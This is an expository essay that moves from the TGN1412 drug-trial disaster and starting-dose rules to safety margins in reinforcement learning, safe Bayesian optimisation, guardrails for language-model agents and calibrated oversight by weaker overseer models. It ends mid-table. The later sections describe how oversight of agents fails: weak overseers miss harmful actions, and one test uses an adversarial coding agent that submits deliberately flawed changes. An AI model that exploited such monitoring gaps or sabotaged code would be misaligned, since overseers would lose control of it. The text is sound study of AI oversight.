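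The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) puts the first infusion of the drug at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00. The earliest severe headache began 50 minutes after an infusion, so the last man received the drug at about the time the first could have begun to feel ill. Waiting two hours after the first man's infusion would probably have spared the other five.

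The people who reviewed the trial had considered the risk of a cytokine storm. An immunologist, writing on TeGenero's notepaper, told the ethics committee that the risk was low but that nobody could completely exclude it. Neither the committee nor the British regulator's medical assessor questioned the short interval between dosing one volunteer and the next. The Royal Statistical Society recommended that researchers justify that interval in advance in future trials.

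The failure came from ignorance of how the drug acted in people in general, not from differences between people. All six men given the drug reacted, so one can be 95 percent confident that the same dose would harm at least 61 percent of similar people, because 0.61⁶ is about 5 percent. A tenfold factor for unusually sensitive people addresses variability, so it didn't address this error.

### Why the monkeys stayed healthy

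St. Clair suggested that small differences between human and monkey CD28 might explain the monkeys' weak response. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that the part of CD28 outside the cell was identical to the human version in the 25 monkeys checked. TGN1412 also attached to monkey and human T cells to a similar extent, but the monkey cells didn't show the rise in calcium that signals activation.

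Later research found a likely reason why people and monkeys reacted differently. Human effector memory cells, a group of experienced T cells, carry CD28 and can release large amounts of inflammatory proteins. The monkeys' effector memory cells lack CD28, so TGN1412 could not attach to them. *Living in LALA land* adds that researchers seem to have underestimated another part of the reaction, in which the antibody's tail must bind to receptors on other cells.

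The monkey study therefore provided very little information about the harmful dose, because its no-effect level was the highest dose tested. If the monkeys had tolerated 500 milligrams per kilogram, the same calculation would have allowed a starting dose ten times as high, even though the drug would have been no safer for people. A wider margin against one kind of harm gave little protection from another, just as dicamba's downwind buffers did not stop its vapour.

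A probabilistic calculation based on the same monkeys would probably have failed too. The men became critically ill at 1/160 of the human equivalent of the dose that had not harmed the monkeys, but the HFPO-DA analysis allows for at most a threefold difference between species beyond the effect of body size. Engineers would make a similar mistake if they tested the shared service on a copy without its database. The copy might handle every request rate they tried, and dividing the highest rate by 100 would give a limit unrelated to the load the database can handle.

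Tests on human cells could have revealed the danger, but only the right kind of test. St. Clair describes later experiments in which human blood cells released large amounts of inflammatory proteins when researchers dried TGN1412 onto the dish, or added it to blood cells mixed with cells from the lining of blood vessels. Monkey blood cells did not respond in the same way.

### Starting from the smallest expected effect

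Sims argues for starting from the *minimal anticipated biological effect level* (MABEL), the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people. This approach changes the endpoint from observed harm to any measurable effect, and it relies on data from human cells where possible.

Sims makes two estimates for TGN1412. In one experiment, human T cells began to multiply at 0.1 micrograms per millilitre of TGN1412's parent antibody. An adult has about 2.5 litres of blood plasma, so 0.25 milligrams would produce that concentration, or roughly 0.003 milligrams per kilogram for a 70-kilogram person.

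The second estimate uses the share of CD28 receptors that the drug occupies. That share is *C*/(*C* + *K*), where *C* is the concentration of unattached antibody and *K* is the concentration at which it occupies half the receptors. The table gives the shares calculated from Sims's figures.

| Dose (mg/kg) | Origin of the dose | Receptors occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Human equivalent of the monkey dose | 99.9% |
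| 1.6 | After the tenfold safety factor | 99% |
| 0.1 | Dose the men received | 90% |
| 0.01 | A further tenfold reduction | 44% |
| 0.001 | Sims's starting dose | 6% |

The extra reduction from 1.6 to 0.1 mg/kg lowered the share of occupied receptors only from 99 to 90 percent, so it was less cautious than it looked. When a response has levelled off, even a large cut in dose may do little to reduce it. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* later reported laboratory measurements of 45 to 80 percent occupancy at the trial dose, still far above the 10 percent that Sims considers a suitable maximum for the first dose of a drug that activates CD28.

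Sims's starting dose of 0.001 milligrams per kilogram is a hundredth of what the men received and 50,000 times lower than the monkeys' no-effect level. It might still have caused some reaction, since Sims did not know how potent TGN1412 was compared with its parent antibody. St. Clair thinks that probably nobody will ever know whether a lower dose would have made the reactions milder. A low starting dose also only postpones the problem, because researchers have to raise the dose until the drug has an effect. The highest dose planned for the TGN1412 trial was 2 milligrams per kilogram, 20 times the dose that harmed all six men.

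### European rules after the trial

A British expert group advised in December 2006 that trials of higher-risk drugs give the first dose to one person and wait long enough for any reaction to appear, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on such trials in 2007. In 2016 a volunteer in France died after repeated doses of another drug, BIA 10-2474, and the agency then revised the guideline to cover more of the stages after the first dose.

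The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) has been in effect since February 2018. It says healthy volunteers should normally start on a dose that produces less exposure than one expected to have a pharmacological effect. Researchers may calculate the starting dose from the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the expected active dose or the no-effect level, depending on how uncertain they are about the drug's target and the relevance of the animal tests. They should use data from the most relevant species, even if another is more sensitive. The guideline discourages testing antibodies and similar drugs in animals that don't respond to them as people do, because the results can be misleading.

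It requires researchers to choose and justify a safety factor that reflects how new the drug is, how steeply its effects rise with dose, whether those effects can be reversed and how well the test animals represent people. It doesn't prescribe a fixed factor, such as ten.

Under the guideline, researchers should stagger dosing at every new dose level, not only the first. One volunteer receives the drug, sometimes alongside another who receives a placebo, and the researchers review the results before treating the rest of the group. How long they wait depends on how the drug acts and how much about it is uncertain. They must stop dosing if one healthy volunteer has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two in the same group have severe but less dangerous ones. They must also set a maximum exposure in advance and compare it with the highest exposure in any individual, not the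 group's average.

Staggering works best against harm that is common and quick. If a drug harms everyone, one volunteer reveals the danger as reliably as six do. If it harms one person in ten, a single volunteer will show no reaction 90 percent of the time, and a group of six will show none 53 percent of the time. Delayed harm can also appear after the waiting period ends, so researchers following the guideline review the results from all earlier groups again before each increase in dose.

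## Learned harm estimates in reinforcement learning

Researchers testing a new drug give people a handful of doses and review the results before each increase. A reinforcement learning agent may try millions of actions, and its training favours those that earn the most reward. To keep the agent from earning reward by causing harm, developers can use *constrained reinforcement learning*, in which the agent receives a cost as well as a reward at every step. For the shared service, the reward might be the number of records collected in a minute, and the cost might be 1 if more than 1% of requests failed in that minute and 0 otherwise.

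The agent has to maximise its expected total reward while its expected total cost stays within a limit *d*:

maximise E[*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …] subject to E[*c*₀ + *γc*₁ + *γ*²*c*₂ + …] ≤ *d*

Here *r* and *c* are the reward and cost at each step, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less.

A *cost critic* is a neural network that predicts the total future cost of taking a given action in a given situation. Developers train it so that each prediction matches the cost observed at that step plus *γ* times the critic's prediction for the next step. A common training method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward. The penalty is the amount by which the predicted cost exceeds the limit *d*, multiplied by a weight that rises while the agent's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues explain in *Safe But Not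 Sorry* (2026) that critics are fragile when costs are rare or noisy.

### Where a margin can enter

Developers can put a margin in the limit, in the critic's harm estimate, or in a filter that checks each action before the agent takes it. If the limit is 5 bad minutes a day, lowering it to 4 creates a margin of 1 and rules out the same actions as adding 1 to every estimate. Changing the estimate is more useful when the added amount varies, for example 0.2 for request rates the agent has often tried and 3 for rates it has never tried. A filter doesn't change the agent's training, so developers can add one to an agent that is already trained, but they also have to supply a fallback action for whatever it blocks. Other methods correct the limit after each observed violation, or take an upper bound on harm across several competing models of the world.

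A margin in any of these places may still fail if the limit applies only to the average. An agent that causes 15 bad minutes on one day in three and none on the others meets an average limit of 5. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the cost that actually occurs each time. In their model, the action level runs from 0 to 1, like a share of the maximum drug dose, and multiplies both the average cost and its random variation. If cost is proportional to the action level, the highest level allowed is

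*τ*/(*μ* + *κ*√(2 ln(1/*δ*)))

where *τ* is the cost limit, *μ* is the average cost at full level, *κ* bounds the size of the random variation and *δ* is the accepted chance of exceeding the limit. With *μ* = 1, *κ* = 0.5, *τ* = 0.8 and *δ* = 1 percent, the agent may act at a level of 0.32. A limit on average cost alone would allow 0.8. If reward is also proportional to the action level, the stricter rule gives up 60 percent of it.

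The agent doesn't know *μ*, so Dragazis and Pacchiano use the highest value consistent with the data. The margin this adds shrinks as data accumulate, while the *κ* term, which covers variability, stays the same. In simulations with ten different cost limits, their algorithm exceeded the limit in 0.02 percent of rounds, compared with 13 to 24 percent for a baseline that limited only the average cost. They compare the algorithm's reward with that of an ideal agent under the same strict limit, so their results don't show how much the strict limit itself reduces reward.

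### Why optimisation wears margins away

Even when a critic's harm estimates are right on average, an agent that searches them for the best action may choose a harmful one. Suppose 100 candidate actions each have a true expected harm two standard errors above the limit, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed. Each action has a 2.28 percent chance of looking safe, which happens when the critic underestimates its harm by more than two standard errors. The chance that all 100 look unsafe is 0.9772¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent, so at least one harmful action looks safe about 90 percent of the time.

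A single harmful action that the critic wrongly passes may be enough to cause harm. The agent takes the most rewarding action that passes, and harmful actions, such as sending requests faster, often earn more reward than safe ones. The agent's chance of doing harm can therefore be close to 90 percent, even though the critic wrongly passes only about one harmful action in 44.

The table shows how the chance depends on the number of harmful candidates and on an extra margin. The margin blocks any action whose estimated harm is within one or two standard errors of the limit.

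| Harmful candidates | No extra margin | 1 standard error | 2 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.13% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 21% | 1.3% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 90% | 13% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 74% | 3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 27% |

Keeping the chance at 5 percent requires a margin of 1.3 standard errors for 100 candidates and 2.4 for 10,000. The margin grows this slowly only because large errors are rare in a normal distribution. If they are more common, searching more candidates requires a much wider margin.

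Developers may miss the problem if they test the critic on a random sample of actions, because its overestimates and underestimates of harm cancel out. The search, however, tends to select actions whose harm is greatly underestimated, and the largest underestimate among 100 independent errors is 2.5 standard errors on average. One-sided review of fish stock assessments creates a similar bias.

A real critic's errors are correlated. A network that underestimates the harm at 900 requests per second probably underestimates it at 910 too. If all 100 errors were identical, the chance that any harmful action looks safe would fall to 2.3 percent, but in those cases all 100 would look safe. An agent can correct an underestimate from experience only after it has caused the harm and observed it, and its search then moves on to the next action whose harm the critic underestimates. An agent that learns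 only from stored records can't correct its estimates this way during training.

### Critics that overestimate harm

*Conservative critics* raise predicted harm during training to counter underestimates. Bethell and colleagues argue that this often makes the predictions so uniformly high that the agent can no longer learn from them. Suppose the true chances of an outage at three request rates are 10, 50 and 90 percent, and the critic's predictions rise to 90, 95 and 99 percent. The order is still right, but the gap between the slowest and fastest rates has shrunk from 80 percentage points to 9. The agent learns from differences between predictions, so it now has little to guide it. All three predictions may also exceed the limit, which leaves the agent no acceptable choice.

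The *uncertain safety critic* applies more pessimism where its predictions are less certain. It measures uncertainty by how strongly an example would change the critic's parameters. The weight on pessimism grows with the logarithm of this uncertainty, and doubles if the predicted cost is above the batch average. For the most uncertain examples, the method also estimates a cost from the nearest examples with confident predictions. That should work where harm changes gradually, but near a sharp threshold those nearest examples may all be on the safe side.

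Bethell and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. In four, a car drives to goals or presses buttons among hazards. In the fifth, a robot arm reaches for a target (FetchReach), and in the sixth, a two-legged robot runs under a speed limit (HalfCheetah). The table gives average reward, then average cost, per episode.

| Task | Cost limit | No safety training | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain safety critic |
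|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
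| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The new critic usually balanced reward and cost better than the other two, but its average cost exceeded the limit in four of the six tasks. On CarButton1, its cost was nearly 40 percent lower than with no safety training but 8 percent higher than the conservative critic's. Safety training sometimes reduced reward substantially. The ordinary critic met the limit on CarButton2 but lost two-thirds of the reward, and the new critic lost about a third on HalfCheetah. Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation in the results. On CarGoal2, for example, the costs range from 5.05 to 5.65, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.0.

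The evidence for flattening comes from CarGoal2, where Bethell and colleagues compared each critic's predictions with the true pattern of hazards. The error in the predicted slope was 0.58 for the ordinary critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for the new one. But the conservative critic had the smallest error in the contrast between safe and unsafe areas, at 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary critic and 0.08 for the new one. Uniform pessimism may therefore cause fewer problems in a filter, which only has to separate safe actions from unsafe ones, than in training, where the agent follows the slope.

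### Safe exploration with Gaussian processes

Engineers who tune a robot or a medical device often have time for only a few dozen trials, and every trial has to be safe. They can model the results with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives each untried setting a predicted value and a standard deviation. The standard deviation grows with distance from the settings they have tried.

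SafeOpt, a widely used algorithm of this kind, starts from settings known to be safe. It makes a cautious estimate of each setting's performance by subtracting a safety margin of *β* standard deviations from the prediction, and it tries only settings whose cautious estimate is above a required minimum. As trials accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks and the set of permitted settings grows.

The mathematical guarantee holds only if *β* is large enough for the true values to stay within the bounds at every setting and after every trial. One valid choice is

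*β* = *B* + (*R*/√*λ*) × √(2 ln(*D*/*δ*))

where *R* bounds the measurement noise, *λ* is the noise variance the model assumes, *D* grows as the trials reveal more, and *δ* is the accepted chance of failure. *B* is an upper bound on the function's *norm*, a number that is higher for functions with larger and more rapid swings.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that the implementations they knew of replaced this formula with a rule of thumb, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4, so the guarantee no longer held. Most practical applications still use a constant such as 2 or 3, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026).

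To test whether this matters in practice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions with a norm of 10. The formula gives a *β* above 10 for these functions, more than five times the usual 2. The researchers drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements from each function and checked whether it stayed within the bounds computed with *β* = 2. On average, the function left its bounds somewhere in 27 percent of the sets.

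A function can leave its bounds without causing an unsafe trial, so they also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. The table gives the share of runs that never started, the share with at least one unsafe trial, and the final performance as a percentage of the best possible improvement over the required minimum.

| Rule for the margin | Never started | Unsafe, average | Unsafe, worst function | Final performance |
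|---|---|---|---|---|
| *β* = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Formula, *B* = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Formula, *B* = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Formula, *B* = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| Limit on slope | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With *β* = 2, the violation rate averaged 4 percent, but on one function 2,862 of the 10,000 runs were unsafe. Engineers can't find a better constant by trial and error, because each failed trial causes the harm they want to prevent. Using the formula with the correct norm stopped the violations, but nearly a third of the runs never started. Doubling *B* as a precaution raised that share to more than two-thirds. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a reliable bound on the norm from the information engineers normally have.

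Their proposed repair, in the last row, bases safety on the steepest slope the function can have and the largest possible measurement error, which it assumes engineers know, instead of on predicted uncertainty. Suppose the shared service's measured spare capacity is 30 percent at 600 requests per second, and the measurement could be wrong by 2 points. If spare capacity falls by at most 0.1 points for each extra request per second, and the operators want to keep 10 percent, the agent can safely go up to 600 + (30 − 2 − 10)/0.1 = 780 requests per second. The Gaussian process still determines which permitted setting to try next, so a poor choice of *β* can waste trials but can't make them unsafe.

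This guarantee holds only if the function is never steeper than assumed. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues set the limit 10 percent above the steepest slope of the true function, which nobody could calculate for a real system. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving the limit from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the slope is about as hard to estimate as the norm, and proposes a method that deliberately overestimates the norm from data, with its own proof of safety. A slope limit also works better for gradual change than for sudden failure. If spare capacity could fall by a full point for each extra request, the agent could go no higher than 618.

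### Limits learned from safe demonstrations

When nobody can specify a cost function, people may still be able to show the agent how to do the task safely. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, recorded 40 human demonstrations, all with zero cost, for each of four simulated driving and navigation tasks. Their method, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate the probability that a situation resembles the demonstrations. The agent receives a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar situation more highly than the closest one in the demonstrations.

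The table gives average reward, then average cost. VICRL, an earlier method, estimates a range of possible constraints from the demonstrations, while SAC-GAIL only imitates the demonstrations.

| Task | No constraint | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 | 11.4 / 0 |
| PointCircle2 | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 | 24.3 / 0 |
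| CarButton1 | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 | 14.1 / 0 |
| CarPush2 | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced cost by 30 to 92 percent but never came close to the human's zero, and in three of the four tasks it also earned less reward than the human. VICRL was safer in three tasks, though in two of those its reward collapsed. On PointGoal1, its cost was higher than the unconstrained agent's. That comparison is slightly unfair because VICRL builds on a different learning algorithm, whose cost without constraints was already 57, but the learned constraint didn't reduce that cost.

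Safe demonstrations, like a run of harmless trials, don't show how much further the agent could safely go. SafeQIL's margin in effect favors familiar situations, so it can be too wide where unfamiliar actions are harmless. SafeQIL may also barely penalize a harmful situation that resembles the demonstrations.

### Buffers that widen with forecast error

An agent can also base its buffer on how accurately it has been predicting the conditions around it. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in simulated driving, where traffic density and the aggressiveness of other drivers changed from one episode to the next. The system forecasts these conditions and uses its recent forecast errors to set a range around the next forecast. It allows an action only if it cautiously predicts that the gap to other vehicles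 will stay above a safe distance, which increases with speed, under a sample of the worst conditions in that range. Larger forecast errors widen the range and therefore the buffer. If no action passes, the car takes a cautious one, such as braking in its lane.

The table shows the results on a merging road when conditions had a 30 percent chance of changing after each episode.

| Method | Collision rate | Reward | Minimum distance |
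|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 17.52% | 10.47 | 19.36 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 | 27.52 |
| Constraint adapted to current conditions | 2.74% | 10.91 | 16.33 |
| Forecast, no allowance for its error | 2.03% | 10.51 | 15.75 |
| Forecast with allowance for its error | 0.21% | 11.73 | 13.78 |

The minimum distance between cars was twice as large under the fixed constraint as under the full method, but the fixed constraint had 32 times as many collisions and reduced the reward by about 6 percent. The full method's reward was 12 percent higher than with no safety layer. A wide buffer therefore worked less well than a narrower one that widened at the right moments. Allowing for forecast error reduced collisions almost tenfold compared with using the forecast alone.

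The benefit also appeared on roads Tomashevskiy had kept out of the main experiment. Collisions fell from 6.18 to 0.49 percent at an intersection and from 7.94 to 0.35 percent on a racetrack. But the simulated conditions changed in a pattern the system could learn to forecast. Past errors are a poor guide to the right width when conditions change in a new way. The experiments didn't separately test which kinds of change the method can handle.

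### Guardrails for language-model agents

A guardrail for a language model usually blocks harmful text and returns a refusal. That may be enough for a chatbot, but an agent that refuses to steer a moving car can cause a crash. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues trained a guardrail called ReGuard that monitors an agent's actions and supplies safe replacements. They define a distance from failure, such as metres to the nearest obstacle or dollars left in a budget. The monitor predicts the smallest value that distance will reach if the agent takes a proposed action and then acts as safely as it can. If the prediction is zero or below, ReGuard's fallback policy takes over.

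In the main test, a language model steered a simulated car using text descriptions of obstacles. When ReGuard's fallback policy drove throughout, it reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs and failed in 18.8 percent. A version with perfect information about the car's position succeeded in 85.2 percent and failed in 13.2 percent. Larger general models that the researchers simply asked to keep the car safe did much worse. GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded in 39.5 percent of runs with minimal reasoning, and GPT-4o succeeded in 31.7 percent.

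ReGuard's monitor flagged only 56 percent of the actions after which its fallback would fail. Pandya and colleagues attribute this to the monitor overestimating the fallback's ability to recover. A margin could help by requiring the predicted distance to stay above some positive number instead of zero. The monitor would then intervene earlier and leave more room for an imperfect recovery, but it would also interrupt more actions that would have been safe.

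The timing of a warning mattered as much as its accuracy. The researchers also trained a version of LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail, to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. This version had the lowest failure rate because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger, which a real car can't do. The agent reached the goal no more often with it than without it. Adding a fallback policy didn't improve success much either, because one step before a crash was often too late to recover.

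ReGuard also helped on two other tasks. In one, an agent had to get a shopping cart below $50 by removing at most five items. When the cart started at $469.89, an unprotected agent removed the wrong items and checked out at $118.98, while with ReGuard the final total was $40.94. ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, compared with four or five for small unprotected models. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven.

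In the third task, ReGuard could only advise a simulated human driver. Its advice reduced failures from 54.7 to 25.4 percent, and it intervened in 62 percent of steps. With a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, failures fell only from 67.8 to 57.1 percent. The researchers had also told ReGuard which way the car should turn, so this task tested how well it could persuade the driver more than how well it could judge danger. A fallback that depends on a person following advice needs a margin for the chance that the person ignores it.

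*Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter with a much larger allowance for its own errors. A classifier estimates whether an action will lead a simulated robot into a hazard within its next 60 actions. The filter then raises the estimated risk, and raises it more when the test data cover the possible situations poorly. If every candidate action looks unsafe, the robot slows down or stops. The robot had three collisions in 10 million actions, while a standard constrained agent with the same reward had 1,000 to 3,000. Stricter filter settings reduced both collisions and reward.

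This result required 5 million unsafe examples and 5 million safe ones, which the researchers collected by letting agents collide in simulation. Nobody could collect that many outages from a real service. Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the data needed to keep both kinds of classification error below a chosen rate. Each time that rate halves, the limit grows by a factor of 4ⁿ, where *n* is the number of measurements that describe a situation. With one measurement the factor is 4, and with ten it is about a million. The data needed in practice may be far less, but the limit offers little reassurance when an agent's situation takes hundreds of measurements to describe.

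Kim and colleagues also applied the filter to a small language model that wrote 16 candidate answers to each prompt. If the classifier flagged all 16 as harmful, the system returned a standard refusal. The rate of harmful answers stayed below the chosen limits, but another learned model supplied the harm labels. An answer that this model wrongly scored as harmless would count as safe in both the filter's test data and the reported results.

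## Margins that adjust after each observed harm

Most of the critics and filters in the previous section need someone to choose a margin before anyone knows how large the estimator's errors will be. An agent can also start with a rough margin and correct it from experience. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this with a single number, λ, that sets how cautious the agent is.

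After each step, the agent observes a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1 (the worst harm). Written so that a higher λ means more caution, the update is

λ(*t*+1) = λ(*t*) + *η*(loss − *α*)

Here *α* is the average loss that people accept, and *η* sets the size of the corrections. If *α* = 0.05 and *η* = 0.5, a step with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. A harmless step lowers it by 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so 19 harmless steps undo the increase. λ therefore stays level over time when one step in 20 is harmful, which matches the accepted average loss of 0.05.

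The shared service has an estimated threshold of 1,000 requests per second. Let λ be the safety margin below that threshold, in hundreds of requests per second, so λ = 3 means a cap of 700. Each minute with an outage counts as a loss of 1 and lowers the cap by 47.5 requests per second, while each minute without one raises it by 2.5.

### Why the average stays near the target

Adding up the updates over *n* steps gives

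average loss = *α* + (final λ − initial λ)/(*ηn*)

The average can exceed the target only if λ has risen. If some level of caution, λ_safe, prevents all harm, λ can't climb more than one correction above it. An agent that starts at or below that level therefore has

average loss ≤ *α* + ((λ_safe − initial λ)/*η* + 1)/*n*

Suppose the agent starts with no margin (λ = 0) and is certain to be harmless only when it sends nothing (λ = 10). The extra term is then 21/*n*, so the bound is 26 percent after 100 minutes, 7.1 percent after 1,000 and 5.2 percent after 10,000.

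The calculation assumes nothing about how likely harm is, so the bound holds under distribution shift and even if an adversary chooses the situations. But it does require high caution to be safe. If other people's traffic can bring the service down while the agent sends nothing, and those outages count as losses, λ keeps rising and the average loss can stay above the target indefinitely. Lekeufack and colleagues note that a safe setting may not exist, and that finding one takes knowledge of the particular domain.

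In a simulated test of the method, a robot crossed a busy area among pedestrians whose movements came from recordings. The rule adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people, with the aim of keeping the nearest person at least two metres away on average. With three of the four values of *η*, the robot reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. With the smallest value, the robot's caution rose too slowly and it collided with someone. A robot with a fixed, high level of caution never reached the goal.

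Standing still wasn't always safe either, because pedestrians sometimes walked into a robot that another method had stopped. The two-metre figure was an average, and even in successful runs the adjusting robot came within 1.1 to 1.3 metres of a person.

### A penalty for leaving the fallback action

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply the rule to language-model agents. At each step, the main agent rates how useful each possible action would be. Several overseers, which can be smaller and weaker models, also rate every action. An action's penalty is the sum, over all the overseers, of the difference between its rating and the fallback action's rating. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

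usefulness − λ × penalty

The fallback has no penalty. Suppose its usefulness is 4 and another action's is 9. If each of five overseers rates the two actions 2 points apart, the penalty is 10, and the agent takes the more useful action only while λ is below 5/10 = 0.5. If the penalty were 2, the agent would take that action until λ reached 2.5. This caution is greatest for actions whose ratings differ most from the fallback's, and its strength changes with experience, whereas a conservative critic's pessimism is fixed.

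The penalty ignores the direction of a difference, so it also applies to actions that the overseers consider more honest than the fallback. λ must not fall below zero, because a negative value would reward the agent for departing from the fallback.

### Violations in two text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures in which players face moral choices while pursuing their goals. At each step, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, rated the usefulness of the player's roughly five possible actions from 0 to 10. Five overseers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the same actions for harm, honesty, respect for other people's autonomy, fairness and trust.

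Separate calls to Sonnet counted each action's violations in 13 categories, such as killing, deception and stealing. The games have no option to do nothing, so the fallback was the action with the fewest violations. The loss was the number of violations above that minimum, so an agent with no clean option lost nothing by choosing the least bad one. (This number can exceed 1, although the proof assumes that losses don't.)

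Each setting had ten runs of 100 steps, with λ starting at 0 and *η* = 0.1. The table gives the average violation rate and reward.

| Target | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
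| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Every rate came within 3 percentage points of its target. Overman and Bayati suggest that the 6.2 percent rate in *Hero of Kendrickstone* was above target because 100 steps were too few for the extra term in the bound to become negligible. In *Pendragon Rising*, the penalty reduced the reward by 21 to 27 percent. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, it reduced the reward by 27 percent at the 5 percent target, by 9 percent at the 10 percent target and not at all at the 15 percent target. Rewards varied enough between runs that the smaller differences may be due to chance.

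The games are a weak test of whether overseers can detect harm, because the system had to count every action's violations before acting to find the fallback. An agent with those counts could have taken the most useful action that had no avoidable violations. The counts also came from the same model that played the game, not from people, so any violation it failed to count is missing from both the feedback and the table. In a separate test with an adversarial coding agent, weaker models kept the share of deliberately flawed changes close to each target.

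### Overseers that barely notice harm

If the overseers rate a harmful action almost the same as the fallback, the action's penalty is small and only a high λ will stop the agent from choosing it. Overman and Bayati prove that the agent takes no harmful action once λ reaches *B*/*κ*, where *B* is the largest advantage in usefulness that any action has over the fallback and *κ* is the smallest penalty on any harmful action. With *B* = 6, a λ of 0.5 is enough if *κ* = 12, but λ has to reach 2 if *κ* = 3.

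A higher λ also blocks harmless actions that just look unusual, so weak overseers make the agent less useful. Weak overseers also let the agent do more harm while λ is still rising. In the worst case, every step is harmful until λ is high enough. With *η* = 0.1 and *α* = 0.05, λ then takes 6 harmful steps to reach 0.5 and 22 to reach 2.

Errors in the overseers' ratings raise the required λ further. If each rating can be off by up to *σ*, the required λ becomes *B*/(*κ* − 2*σ*), where *κ* is now the smallest penalty that accurate ratings would give. The error counts twice because the ratings of both the action and the fallback can be wrong. With *κ* = 12 and *σ* = 4, the required λ triples from 0.5 to 1.5. At *σ* = 6 the guarantee no longer holds, because a harmful action might have no penalty at all, and no value of λ could then block it.

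### A safety filter with an adaptive threshold

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses a related rule to decide when a learned filter should take control from an agent. The filter predicts a safety value for each action a simulated car is about to take. An ordinary filter switches to a fallback policy when this value drops below a fixed threshold. Huriot and colleagues add a margin to the threshold, based on the filter's past errors.

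One step later, the filter recomputes the safety value from the car's new observations to check whether its prediction was too high and by how much. The margin is a percentile of these overestimates. In the first task, which accepts a miss rate of 20 percent, a miss (an overestimate larger than the margin) raises the percentile by 4 points, and any other step lowers it by 1 point. After enough misses, the filter switches to the fallback regardless of its prediction. Because the margin depends on prediction errors, the filter can become more cautious before the car has hit anything.

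In that task, a car had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. The researchers trained the filter on steady driving, then disturbed the car's speed and steering at random. In the harder CarGoal task, the car drove among fixed and movable obstacles using only images. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps per run, with the number of steps under the fallback policy in brackets. A run lasted about 600 steps in the simple task and 1,000 in CarGoal.

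| Conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
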